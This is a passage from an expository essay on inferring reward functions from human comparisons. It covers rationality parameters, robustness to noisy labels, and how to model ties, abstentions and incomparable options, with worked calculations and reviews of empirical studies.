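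Finally, seven people gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards, which the experimenters showed them on screen. The experimenters deliberately made demonstrating hard by using slippery controls and running the program at six steps a second, but they set no time limit for comparisons. For each reward, they fitted β to the data from the other four. Fitting improved the results for demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was clearest when the learner could choose the kind of feedback (p = 0.0001), because a learner whose β reflects how unreliable demonstrations are can choose comparisons instead.

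The direction of these results is plausible, but the p-values deserve some caution because the 35 trials came from only seven people, and trials from the same person are not independent. Ghosal and colleagues also say that how to obtain β remains an open question, since their method assumes that one can get a person to adopt a known reward.

### Learners that meet wrong labels

Most systems that learn from comparisons let a neural network learn the reward scale instead of fitting β. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark that tests how well such systems learn from imperfect teachers. The teachers are programs that have access to the true reward, and each departs from perfect answers in one way. "Mistake" always identifies the better clip but reports the wrong one 10% of the time. "Stoc" follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. Others skip questions, call close pairs equal,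 or give more weight to the end of a clip.

Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, on two simulated walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both did fairly well with teachers that gave no wrong labels, but often did poorly with the Mistake and Stoc teachers.

These two teachers make different kinds of errors. Mistake's 10% of wrong answers correspond to a lapse rate of 20%, which the learners' formula doesn't include. But Stoc follows the formula the learners assume, so an incorrect model of the answers can hardly explain all of the poor results. A flexible network that sees each question once may fit the errors as well as the correct answers.

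Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, try to remove wrong labels before they harm training. They rely on a finding from other areas of machine learning that neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors. An answer to which the network assigns a very low probability early in training is therefore suspect.

RIME sets its threshold from the least probable answer that it trusted in the previous round. If the network gave every trusted answer a probability of at least 90.5%, it would give a flipped version of any of them at most 9.5%, so the threshold starts at 9.5%. Because the agent keeps encountering new situations, RIME adds some slack, which shrinks over time. It drops answers whose probability is below the threshold, except those below one in a thousand, which it reverses and uses for training.

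Cheng and colleagues tested the method with the Mistake teacher at five error rates of up to 30%. The table shows averages over all five rates, with a score for the first three tasks and the percentage of successful attempts for the last three.

| Task | PEBBLE | RIME |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | 692 | 838 |
| Cheetah | 605 | 602 |
| Quadruped | 209 | 416 |
| Button Press | 50% | 86% |
| Sweep Into | 19% | 52% |
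| Hammer | 26% | 42% |

The results varied widely between runs, especially on the last two tasks. Filtering also doesn't remove the need for more answers. On Button Press with 10,000 answers, RIME succeeded 99.9% of the time at an error rate of 10% but only 39% of the time at 30%. Doubling the number of answers raised the success rate at 30% error to 80%.

Cheng and colleagues also asked five students with no background in robotics to train a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. With 100 of their answers, RIME produced consecutive backflips and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. Nearly 40% of the students' answers disagreed with a reward function that experts had written for the task. Cheng and colleagues call this an error rate, but some of the students may have had a different idea of a good backflip.

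That possibility makes filtering risky for reward disambiguation. RIME checks each answer against the reward network's current predictions. If the network already favors "right end", an honest "A" looks like a wrong label, and RIME would change it to "B" if the network were confident enough. Bayes' rule would at least treat the answer as evidence against "right end". Filtering is therefore safest when errors are random and in the minority, and when the network's early estimate of the task is roughly right.

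B-Pref's Mistake and Stoc teachers also never improve. Abdel Sadek and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption and study people who are still learning what they like. If we assume only that a person's choices get close to the best on average over time, the learner can work out which option is best, but no method can guarantee a good estimate of how much better it is. If the person is Boltzmann-rational and their estimates of the rewards converge on the truth, the learner can recover the rewards from how often they choose each option, because the rate of remaining mistakes depends on the gaps between the rewards. But this second result takes β as known, so it doesn't remove the need to calibrate.

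### Behaviour does not separate values from errors

Every method so far assumes something about how people err. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) conclude that a learner cannot infer both values and errors from behaviour without such assumptions, even if it has seen everything a person would do in every situation.

They describe a person as a reward function paired with a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. Any reward function can produce a given behaviour if it is paired with the right planner. Suppose someone always picks clip A. The person may want the coin and choose well, or may want the character to reach the right end and reliably choose the worse clip. The person may also want nothing and have a planner that outputs "A" whatever the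 reward.

The Boltzmann formula has a small version of this problem. With β = −2, a person who wants "right end" picks clip A 88.1% of the time, exactly as often as a person with β = 2 who wants "coin". The agent can tell the candidates apart only because its programmer ruled out negative values of β.

A preference for simple explanations doesn't exclude the strange pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Reversing both the reward and the planner's response to it in any sensible pair leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds only a few instructions to the program, so simplicity can't distinguish what people want from its exact opposite. Some degenerate pairs are even simpler. One gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for everything else, which makes the person perfectly rational.

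This argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the correct pair had a very short description. The claim that a sensible account of human values is much more complex than the degenerate ones is a conjecture, and the paper's evidence for it is mainly how varied human biases and judgements of rationality are. Even if the conjecture is wrong, the reversed pair is enough to defeat the appeal to simplicity.

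For any policy the agent adopts, there is a reward function that behaviour alone can't rule out and under which the policy's regret is at least half the maximum possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about values or rationality that it cannot get from observation. People evidently have them, since they often agree about when someone else has made a mistake. A control question also relies on one, because the experimenter has to decide that falling into a pit is worse than getting the coin, and that a person who picks the pit has made an error.

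### Whether modest assumptions are enough

Armstrong and Mindermann say their result is no reason for despair, because many possible assumptions lie between assuming nothing and assuming the Boltzmann formula. If people choose better options more often than worse ones, and the model of their errors is roughly right, one might expect the inferred reward to be roughly right too.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, find some support for this. They first prove that, for any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, one can construct a person who behaves almost exactly like the model in every situation, yet the learner infers a reward very far from the true one. This person differs from the model at exactly the actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

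They then add a condition, strong log-concavity, which roughly means that raising an option's reward never makes people less likely to choose it. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the average gap between the model and the person's actual behaviour. This gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. A more accurate model of the person therefore guarantees a tighter limit on the error.

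Simulations in grid worlds and in the game Lunar Lander followed this pattern. The researchers also recorded ten people playing, who often crashed because they did not allow properly for gravity. As the learner's model of the players moved from near-perfect play towards their actual play, the error in the inferred reward fell. A more accurate model therefore helped, but it was built from records of the same people's play.

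In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), treating every kind of irrational person as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10 harmed reward inference far more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a person who looks only a few steps ahead goes to a small reward nearby because they don't see a large one further away. The learner wrongly concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one.

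Skalse and Abate (2024) are much more pessimistic than Hong and colleagues. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, they conclude that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward. A wrong β alone is tolerable, unlike a wrong discount rate, which sets how much less a later reward counts.

The two papers reach different conclusions partly because they measure error differently. Hong and colleagues use the distance between the numbers in the two reward functions. Skalse and Abate point out that this distance can be tiny even when the rewards lead to opposite behaviour. A reward of 0.01 for taking the coin and a reward of −0.01 differ by only 0.02, yet an agent would seek the coin under one and avoid it under the other. Skalse and Abate instead use a measure that is zero only when two rewards rank all policies in the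 same order.

Hong and colleagues also assume that a single reward function fits the data best. They acknowledge that this assumption is strong and make it for simplicity, but it sets aside the ambiguity that makes an agent ask questions. Their bound is therefore weak evidence that modest assumptions are enough for reward disambiguation.

With only two mirror-image candidates, a much weaker assumption is enough. If people pick the clip that better matches what they want more than half the time, and their errors are independent, the right candidate will eventually become the more probable one for any positive β the agent uses. If they pick it less than half the time, more answers will make the agent more certain of the wrong candidate. Good results on control questions don't rule this out, because the controls may lack whatever misleads people. For example, a tester who wants the coin but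 mistakenly thinks the character in clip B picked it up on its way to the end will choose B, and can still answer every question about pits correctly.

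## Offering and reading "about equal" and "cannot say"

The calculations so far treat every reply as a choice between clip A and clip B. But people may also find the clips equally good, miss what happened or not want to answer, and a form with only two buttons can't record this. The designer has to decide which other answers to offer, and the agent needs a rule for turning each into evidence.

### Which answers to allow

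Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors two further buttons, "tie" and "can't tell". They told contractors to click "tie" if both clips looked about the same, and "can't tell" if they did not understand a clip or found it hard to evaluate. In a pendulum-balancing task, contractors could expect many ties where the pendulum had fallen over, and many "can't tells" where it was off the side of the screen. For the Atari games, the researchers asked contractors to avoid "can't tell" unless they were truly confused.

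The wording of such buttons matters. Clips A and B don't look alike, since the character takes the coin in one and runs past it in the other. A person who values both outcomes equally should report a tie, but would not if they took the instruction about clips that "look about the same" literally. "They are equally good" avoids this problem because it is about value, not appearance.

"Can't tell" also covers two situations. The viewer may not have seen whether the character touched the coin, or may have seen everything and still be unable to rank the clips. In the second case, a better clip will not help. In a study with simulated and real robots, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019, *Asking Easy Questions*) also asked people after each comparison whether they could tell the difference between the two options. This takes an extra click, but it shows which replies come from people who saw no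 difference.

For the coin question, a form could therefore offer "A is better", "B is better", "equally good", "I can't see enough to judge", "I can see what happens but can't rank them" and "skip". Some people will still click "equally good" for options they cannot compare, and detecting this requires a follow-up question, the small-improvement test.

### What happens when people have to choose

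In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) studied what a forced choice hides by asking people 15 questions about two imaginary patients who both needed the only available kidney. The questions listed each patient's age, drinking habits and number of dependent children. One group of 62 people could pick either patient or "flip a coin to decide who receives the kidney", while a second group of 60 had to pick a patient.

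The table adds up the votes over all 15 questions. The majority patient is the one who got more votes on a question, and on every question this was the same patient in both groups.

| Group | Majority patient | Minority patient | Coin flip | Majority share, ignoring coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could choose a coin flip | 581 | 74 | 275 | 88.7% |
| Had to pick a patient | 751 | 149 | not offered | 83.4% |

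Two simple ways of handling the first group's 275 undecided votes fail to predict the second group's result. Dropping them gives the majority patients 88.7% of the vote, which is too high. Splitting each one equally between the two patients gives 718.5 votes to 211.5, or 77.3%, which is too low. McElfresh and colleagues rejected both rules statistically (p < 0.01 for each).

About 71% of the undecided votes would have to go to the majority patient to reproduce the forced result. Dropping these votes assumes that undecided people lean towards the majority patient as often as everyone else, while splitting them evenly assumes that they don't lean either way. On these totals, undecided people lean the same way as the others but less strongly. The p-values are probably too small, because the tests treat all 1,830 answers as independent even though each person gave 15.

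The choice of rule can change who wins. In an invented example from McElfresh and colleagues, sixteen people vote 10 to 6 for X over Y when they have to choose. When they may also be undecided, X gets 4 votes, Y gets 5, and 7 people are undecided. Counting each undecided answer as half a vote for each side then makes Y the winner by 8.5 to 7.5.

One of the 15 questions is especially hard to explain as a close call. Of the 62 people offered a coin flip, 35 chose it, but in the group that had to pick a patient, 54 of 60 picked the same one. Most people evidently saw a difference and agreed on its direction, but many did not want it to decide who got the kidney. McElfresh and colleagues describe a similar pattern for two patients who differ only in that one has three drinks a week and the other four. Almost everyone who has to choose picks the lighter drinker, while most people who are offered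 the coin flip take it.

Both facts are hard to explain together with the Boltzmann formula, which uses a single reward gap for both. If 90% of people agree, the gap must be fairly large or β must be high. But then few people should see the options as about equal.

The wording may explain part of this. "Flip a coin" is a way of deciding who gets the kidney, and some people may choose it because they think it's fair or don't want to be responsible for the decision. Fewer of them might have chosen an "equally good" button.

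### Half votes, deletion and a threshold

To see what an agent should do with "about equal", it helps to add a candidate reward that predicts this answer. Call it "either", because it is satisfied whether the character takes the coin or reaches the right end:

| Candidate reward | Clip A | Clip B | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| "coin" | 1 | 0 | 0.45 |
| "right end" | 0 | 1 | 0.45 |
| "either" | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |

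The simplest approach is to delete these answers. Christiano and colleagues left out every comparison that a contractor had marked "can't tell". If the agent also deletes "about equal" answers, "either" stays at 0.10 no matter how many people answer "about equal".

They treated ties differently, counting each as half a vote for either clip. Their network learns by minimising a loss, and for a tie this loss is

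−½ × log P(A) − ½ × log P(B)

The loss is smallest when P(A) and P(B) are both one half, so a tie pushes the network to give the two clips equal rewards. An agent that uses Bayes' rule can do something similar by multiplying each candidate's probability by the square root of P(A) × P(B). With β = 2 this is √(0.881 × 0.119) = 0.324 under "coin" and "right end", and √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5 under "either". The new probability of "either" is

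0.5 × 0.10 / (0.324 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 0.15

Half votes move the agent in the right direction, but they do not come from a real answer model. Under "coin", the figures for "A", "B" and "about equal" add up to 1.32, but probabilities must add up to 1. Two ties also have the same effect as one "A" and one "B", so the agent cannot distinguish someone who twice called the clips about equal from someone who contradicted herself.

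A threshold model gives "about equal" a probability of its own. Suppose that a person scores each clip as β times its reward plus a random error, as in the account behind the Boltzmann formula, but names a winner only if the two scores differ by more than a threshold δ (delta). Otherwise the person answers "about equal". Bıyık and colleagues take their version of this model from a 1977 paper by K. Krishnan. With β written in, the formulas are

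P(A | R) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − β × [R(A) − R(B)]))

P(B | R) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + β × [R(A) − R(B)]))

P(equal | R) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A | R) × P(B | R)

The three probabilities add up to 1. When δ is 0, the third is 0 and the other two are the ordinary Boltzmann probabilities.

Take β = 2 and δ = 1, which means that people tend not to name a winner when the clips differ by less than half a point of reward. Under "coin",

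P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(1 − 2)) = 0.731

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(1 + 2)) = 0.047

P(equal) = 6.389 × 0.731 × 0.047 = 0.22

"Right end" swaps the first two and also gives "about equal" a probability of 0.22. Under "either" the gap is zero, so P(A) and P(B) are both 0.269 and P(equal) is 0.46. After one answer of "about equal", the probability of "either" is

0.46 × 0.10 / (0.22 × 0.90 + 0.46 × 0.10) = 0.19

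So after the same reply, the probability of "either" is 0.10, 0.15 or 0.19, depending on the treatment. Under the threshold model, three such answers with independent errors would raise it to about 0.50. None of the three treatments changes the odds between "coin" and "right end", because those candidates have gaps of the same size in opposite directions.

Offering "about equal" also makes the remaining answers more reliable, because many people who would have clicked the wrong clip now say the clips are about equal. Under the threshold model, the answer "A" is 0.731 / 0.047 = 15.4 times as probable under "coin" as under "right end", compared with 7.4 times when people have to choose. An agent that deletes ties and interprets the other answers with the plain Boltzmann formula therefore learns nothing from the ties and too little from each "A".

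These figures depend on the threshold. People with a high threshold say "about equal" often, so each such answer is weaker evidence, but when they do pick a clip it means more:

| δ | P(equal) under "coin" | P(equal) under "either" | "Either" after one "about equal" | Odds for "coin" over "right end" after one "A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 10.8 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 15.4 to 1 |
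| 2 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 27.8 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.12 | 40.2 to 1 |

Control questions can measure the threshold as they can measure β. The agent needs pairs of clips that every candidate values equally, such as two different routes to a coin at the right-hand end of the level. If a share q of the answers to such pairs is "about equal", then

δ = ln[(1 + q) / (1 − q)]

A share of 46% gives a δ of 1.0. Showing the same clip twice would make the estimate too high, because people would notice that the clips were identical.

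### How well the threshold model does

The threshold model casts some doubt on McElfresh and colleagues' use of the kidney totals as evidence against the assumption that people are undecided only between options of nearly equal value. The model assumes that people choose the coin flip whenever the difference seems too small. If all 15 questions are treated as one, it fits the first group's votes with a score gap of 1.48 and a threshold of 0.97. With the same gap and no threshold, it gives the majority patients 81% of the votes, close to the 83.4% they received in the group that had to pick. The totals therefore rule out halving and deletion more clearly than they rule out indecision over small differences.

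The individual question is better evidence for their view. On that question, 35 of 62 people chose the coin flip. From this, the formula predicts that 71% of the other group would pick the majority patient, but 90% did. With about 60 people in each group and 15 questions to pick from, part of this difference could still be chance.

Bıyık and colleagues tested the model only on simulated people whose answers followed it. In four robot and control tasks, learners that offered "about equal" received fewer wrong answers and learned faster than those that didn't. To find out whether the ties themselves helped, the researchers reran the learners but discarded every "about equal" reply. Learning got worse in three of the tasks and hardly changed in the fourth. They also gave each simulated person a threshold between 0 and 2 that the learner didn't know. The learner did worse than when it knew the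 threshold, but still better than with forced choices.

Their study with human participants used only forced choices. The simulations therefore show that ties are worth using if people behave as the formula assumes, but they don't provide evidence that people behave this way.

For some questions, "about equal" is the most useful answer. Suppose the agent has already learned that people want the coin and that each second of delay subtracts 0.1 points. It assigns equal probability to the coin being worth 0.5, 1 or 1.5 points. To find out which, it shows two clips. In one, the character makes a ten-second detour to get the coin, and in the other, the character skips it. If the coin is worth 1 point, the two clips are equally good.

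With β = 10 and δ = 1, one answer of "about equal" raises the probability of the middle value from 0.33 to 0.94. If the person has to choose a clip and the coin is worth 1 point to them, they pick at random. Either choice leaves the middle value at 0.33 and makes one of the other two values the most probable, so the agent would need two contradictory answers to reach the same conclusion.

### When a missing answer is evidence

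Deleting an answer is harmless if people are equally likely to give it under every candidate reward, as when someone skips a question about coins because the phone rang. The answer's probability is then the same factor in every term of Bayes' rule, so it cancels out.

The trouble starts when the chance of abstaining depends on what the person wants. Suppose that the clips often stop a moment too early, so that viewers can see whether the character took the coin but not always whether it reached the right end. People who care about the coin can nearly always answer, and abstain 10% of the time. People who care about the right end abstain 40% of the time. An abstention is then four times as probable under "right end" as under "coin":

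P(abstain | right end) / P(abstain | coin) = 0.40 / 0.10 = 4

If these two candidates start out equally likely, one abstention raises the probability of "right end" to 0.8, while an agent that discards the abstention leaves it at 0.5.

Answered questions are also evidence. A person answers with probability 0.9 under "coin" and 0.6 under "right end", so each answer is 1.5 to 1 evidence for "coin" before the agent looks at which clip the person chose. If someone abstains on four questions out of ten, the four abstentions and six answers together give odds of 4⁴ / 1.5⁶, or about 22 to 1, for "right end". If they answer all ten, the odds are about 58 to 1 for "coin".

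These odds are reliable only if the two abstention rates are accurate. A cautious person might abstain 40% of the time whatever they wanted, so four abstentions out of ten would not be evidence of what they wanted. An agent that assumed the rates above would still become confident that this person wanted the character to reach the right end. Before it uses abstentions as evidence, the agent should check how often the same person abstains on control questions where both the coin and the end of the level are clearly visible. If it can't estimate how the rates differ between candidate rewards, it is safer to delete the abstentions and record how many it deleted.

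Asking people why they abstained may be even better. If someone clicks "I can't see enough to judge", the problem is with the clip, and the agent can show a longer one.

### Why people decline to choose

In the threshold model, people are undecided because the options are too close. McElfresh and colleagues collected other explanations from psychology, philosophy and economics. Shoppers may refuse to choose when no product is good enough. People with two very attractive options may put off deciding because giving up either is unpleasant. Others are torn because each option is better in some respect. In moral cases, people may not want to "play god".

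To compare the explanations, the researchers turned most of them into formulas. Each of the three answers gets a score, which takes the place of β times the reward in the Boltzmann formula. The formulas differ in how they calculate the scores. Here u is the value of an option to the person, and t is a constant that sets how readily they are undecided:

| Cause of indecision | Score of the answer "A" | Score of "undecided" |
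|---|---|---|
| Small difference | u(A) − u(B) | t |
| Large difference | u(A) − u(B) | twice the size of the gap, minus t |
| Both bad | u(A) | t |
| Both good | u(A) | twice the lower of u(A) and u(B), minus t |
| Conflict between features | A's advantage on the feature where it does worst against B | t |

The score of "B" follows the same pattern with the options swapped. McElfresh and colleagues included the large-difference formula only for completeness, since it is odd to be undecided when one option is far better.

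The cause of an undecided answer matters for reward disambiguation because it can reverse which candidate reward the answer supports. Suppose the candidate "either" gives both clips a reward of 1, while the candidate "neither" gives both 0 because it rewards something else, such as a character avoiding all danger. The gap between the clips is zero under both candidates, so if people are undecided because the gap is small, their answer cannot distinguish the candidates. Let u be 2 times the reward and t be 1. If people are undecided when both options are bad, an undecided answer has a probability of 0.58 under "neither" and 0.16 under "either", which is 3.7 to 1 evidence for "neither". If people are undecided when both options are good, the probabilities swap and the answer is 3.7 to 1 evidence for "either".

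In their second study, McElfresh and colleagues tested which cause fits people best. Each participant saw 40 random pairs of patients. As before, one group could choose a coin flip and the other could not. A few extra questions included a patient who had already died, and the researchers excluded anyone who gave that patient the kidney. This left 132 people in each group. The researchers also removed 26 people from the first group who never chose the coin flip.

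For each person, the researchers fitted every model to 20 answers and tested it on the other 20. They compared the models of the five causes with a standard logit model, random choice, and a small neural network that predicts answers without explaining them. The table shows how many people's held-out answers each model predicted best.

| Model | Could choose a coin flip | Had to pick a patient |
|---|---|---|
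| Small difference | 29 | 26 |
| Large difference | 11 | 31 |
| Both bad | 8 | 1 |
| Both good | 22 | 1 |
| Conflict between features | 0 | 2 |
| Standard logit | 5 | 4 |
| Random choice | 1 | 6 |
| Neural network | 30 | 61 |

A small difference was the most common explanation among those who could choose the coin, but it was the best model for only 27% of them. The "both good" rule did well in that group but almost never in the other. McElfresh and colleagues suggest that people may use that rule only when they can express indecision, or that the study's assumptions about forced answers may be wrong.

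Sorting people into types on this basis would be a mistake, because the margins were small. For a typical person, the "both good" model gave the actual answer a probability of about 0.44, compared with 0.43 for the small-difference model and 0.41 for the standard logit model. With only 20 answers to fit and 20 to test, chance will often determine which model does best for a given person. Another reason for caution is that the large-difference formula was the best model for 31 people in the group that had to pick, although few people would describe their own indecision that way.

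Conflict between features performed worst, but the test was harsh because the formula counts only the feature on which an option does worst. A patient who is thirty years younger but has one more drink a day gets almost no credit for being younger. A formula that gave more weight to the other features might fit better.

The small-difference model is a reasonable default for an agent that has to use one model for everybody. The researchers fitted five models to answers from 100 people and predicted the rest, including the answers of people they had left out. The small-difference model did best among those who could choose the coin, but its advantage is too small to justify ignoring the other causes. An agent that gets an undecided answer could ask whether both clips are fine, both are poor, the difference is too small to matter, or each is better in some way. It would learn whether the person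 meant "either" or "neither" much faster by asking than by using a better formula.

### Skipping and ties in simulated training

Two of the simulated teachers in B-Pref, Lee and colleagues' benchmark, leave some questions undecided. The Equal teacher reports a tie when the two clips have similar total rewards, and the learner counts this as half a vote for each clip. The Skip teacher gives no answer when both clips have a low total reward, and the learner deletes the question. Otherwise, both teachers always pick the clip with the higher total reward. Each sets its cut-off at a tenth of the agent's current average total reward over a clip of that length, so the cut-off changes with the agent's progress.

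On the harder of the two walking tasks, in which the agent controls a four-legged robot, learners did better with the Equal and Skip teachers than with Oracle, even though Oracle answers every question without error. Lee and colleagues do not test why. One possible reason is that Oracle picks a winner even when the clips differ by a tiny amount, and each such answer pushes the network to give nearly identical clips different rewards. A half vote instead pushes their rewards closer together.

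Christiano and colleagues also say that ties give the network significant information as long as they are not too common. When they replaced the contractors with a program that knew the game score, the program often compared two clips in which the agent scored nothing, and it reported a tie.

Lee and colleagues did not compare deleting skips with learning from them, so the Skip results don't show that deletion is best. This teacher skips only when both clips are poor, and an agent that knew this could lower its estimate of both rewards. Deletion loses that information. In the coin example, "coin" and "right end" each give one of the clips the full reward, so if the cut-off were half a point, this teacher would never skip the question under either candidate. A skip would therefore show that the list of candidates was incomplete.

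These teachers also know exactly how good each clip is and apply a fixed cut-off. In the kidney studies, people's reasons for not choosing varied, and the researchers could not identify those reasons from the answers.

### Forced labels and language models

Much of the human feedback used to train language models comes from forced choices. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* that companies typically show annotators two possible responses and ask which is better, with limited instructions. The principles behind the answer can conflict. In their example, a user complains of tiredness and trouble concentrating. One reply lists possible illnesses, another sends the user to a doctor, and a third is reassuring. The annotator's preference depends on how they rank accuracy, referral to experts and the user's peace of mind.

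A label that records only the winner leaves out that ranking and whether the annotator found the choice easy. In two public datasets of safety judgements, Buyl and colleagues found that annotators frequently used their discretion arbitrarily. They did not study ties, so their results do not show how many annotators would have declined to choose. But a "can't rank them" button would let annotators mark cases where the principles conflict, and a learner could then avoid treating those choices as firm preferences.

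Developers also use language models as annotators, partly because they cost less than people, so it matters whether models abstain when people would. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) put kidney questions to several language models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and offered the coin flip as a third option. All of the models chose it far less often than people did, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, which chose it more than the other models.

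To check whether the wording was responsible, the researchers replaced the coin flip with four other answers: both patients deserve the kidney, neither does, they are too similar, or more information is needed. This made some difference for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the models still rarely chose the undecided option. Developers have since replaced most of these models with newer ones, which may behave differently.

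Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller open models on 3,960 answers from McElfresh's second study. Before training, none of them was ever undecided. Afterwards they often chose the coin flip, but in over 60% of those cases the person had picked a patient. When the person had chosen the coin flip, the models failed to choose it over 75% of the time. The researchers conclude that the models did not learn when indecision is appropriate.

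That conclusion needs some qualification, because the models were given only the descriptions of the two patients, not information about who was answering. Suppose that 30% of people choose the coin in every case, about the rate in McElfresh's first study. A model that also chose it 30% of the time would match the population perfectly. But 70% of its coin flips would be in cases where the person had picked a patient, and it would miss 70% of the person's coin flips. A fairer test would compare how often the model and the whole group are undecided on each question.

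The low rate before training is harder to explain away. If an agent asks a language model instead of a person about the two clips, and the model confidently answers "A", the agent should not conclude that people would find the question easy. Before using the model's abstentions, or lack of them, as evidence, the agent would have to compare the model's answers with people's answers to the same questions.

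## Telling a tie from options that cannot be compared

Someone who cannot rank clips A and B may still click "equally good", because neither seems better to them. But a tie means that both clips have the same reward. If the clips are incomparable, neither is better and they aren't equally good, so no single number for each clip can describe the person's preferences.

Suppose clip A+ matches clip A except that the character reaches the coin two seconds sooner. A person prefers A+ to A, but answers "equally good" when comparing either clip with B. If the agent takes both answers as exact ties, then R(A) = R(B) and R(A+) = R(B), so R(A+) = R(A), and it concludes that saving two seconds is worth nothing. If it asks only about A and B and takes that answer as an exact tie, it wrongly expects any saving of time, however tiny, to decide whether the character should take the coin or run to the end.

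### The small-improvement test

A follow-up question can reveal the difference. Suppose again that each second of delay costs 0.1 points, this time under every candidate reward.

1. Find a pair, such as A and B, that the person leaves undecided.
2. Improve A slightly, in a way that every candidate reward counts as better. Here A+ saves two seconds, worth 0.2 points. Check that the person prefers A+ to A.
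3. Ask the person to compare A+ with B.
4. Improve B by the same amount and ask the person to compare B+ with A.

If A and B are exactly equal, A+ should beat B and B+ should beat A. If the person stays undecided in both comparisons, A and B were not equal. If only B+ wins, B was probably slightly better than A from the start.

The test comes from philosophy, and its best-known example is Joseph Raz's, which Henrik Andersson and Nien-hê Hsieh retell in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. A person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. R. Duncan Luce, whose choice axiom led to the Boltzmann formula, published an older version about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard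 Raiffa.

The person has to compare the options in the same respect at every step. One career may clearly offer more financial security even if nobody can say which offers the greater sense of purpose. If the agent asks "Which clip is better?", the viewer may judge by speed in one question and by coins in the next, so the agent should ask something more specific, such as which clip comes closer to what the player should do.

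### What a failed test can mean

If the test fails, meaning that the person stays undecided after both improvements, philosophers disagree about what this shows.

Raz concludes that the options are incomparable. He also argues that refusing to compare can be part of valuing something. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them money to leave their spouse for a month, and offering slightly more would not change that. Raz thinks people who would compare companionship with money are not capable of companionship, although they may live well in other ways. He does not infer from the indignation that companionship is worth more than money.

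In *The possibility of parity*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2002) argues that such options may still be comparable. They can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative, and their fields are so different that it would be odd to call them exactly equal. But Mozart is clearly more creative than a bad sculptor. She imagines a series of sculptors that runs from the bad one to Michelangelo, each slightly better than the last. Chang thinks that one small improvement of a single kind cannot make two comparable artists incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

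Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable with". Similar reasoning would show that a heap of sand remains a heap however many grains one removes, because no single grain makes the difference.

John Broome explains the undecided cases by vagueness. Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs would not settle it. "Better than" may also have borderline cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of this view hold that one of the three ordinary relations applies, but it is indeterminate which one. Broome goes further and argues that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability, but several philosophers have published counterexamples to a principle his argument depends on. In *The small improvement argument*, Espinoza (2008) makes the more modest claim that the test cannot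 distinguish incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy.

Finally, the person may be undecided because they don't know a fact that would show whether one clip is better, such as whether the character lost a life just after the clip ended. Improving one clip by two seconds doesn't reveal that fact, so the person may stay undecided.

Ignorance is the easiest of these explanations to check, because the agent can supply the missing fact and ask again. Incomparability, parity and vagueness can all produce the same answers, so more questions of this kind will not tell them apart.

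Vagueness and parity may call for different ways of storing what the agent has learned. If "better" is vague, the agent can keep several complete reward functions, one for each reasonable way of making the word precise. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that ranges of values cannot represent parity, which would rule out storing a range for each clip. Rabinowicz leaves open whether a list of several numbers for each option could do better.

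Averaging whatever the agent stores into a single number is a value judgement. Burone and Decancq (2026), in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, show this for measures of well-being. When people's preferences are incomplete, the data give a range for each person, and turning those ranges into a complete ranking requires a normative choice.

### How large the improvement must be

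People may not notice small differences, which would undermine the whole test. A viewer could stay undecided between A+ and B even if clips A and B are exactly equal, because a two-second difference is too small to notice.

Random error aside, a person in the threshold model overlooks any difference smaller than δ / β. With δ = 1, a careful viewer with β = 10 overlooks differences below 0.1 points, or one second, while a viewer with β = 2 overlooks differences below five seconds.

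An undecided answer about A and B then shows only that their rewards are close. If B is ahead by almost 0.1, the careful viewer won't notice. A+ has to improve on A by almost 0.1 to match B and by another 0.1 to be noticeably better, so an agent that improves only A needs an improvement of twice the smallest difference people notice. Also comparing an improved B with the original A halves this requirement. The improved version of whichever clip was ahead leads the other clip by at least the full improvement, so any improvement of more than 0.1 should produce a winner in at least one of the two questions.

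Random errors make the test weaker. Suppose A and B are exactly equal and the careful viewer follows the threshold model. The viewer is undecided about them 46% of the time. Suppose also that someone who cannot compare the clips is undecided 46% of the time, both before and after the improvement. The table shows how much the agent learns from one undecided answer about A+ and B.

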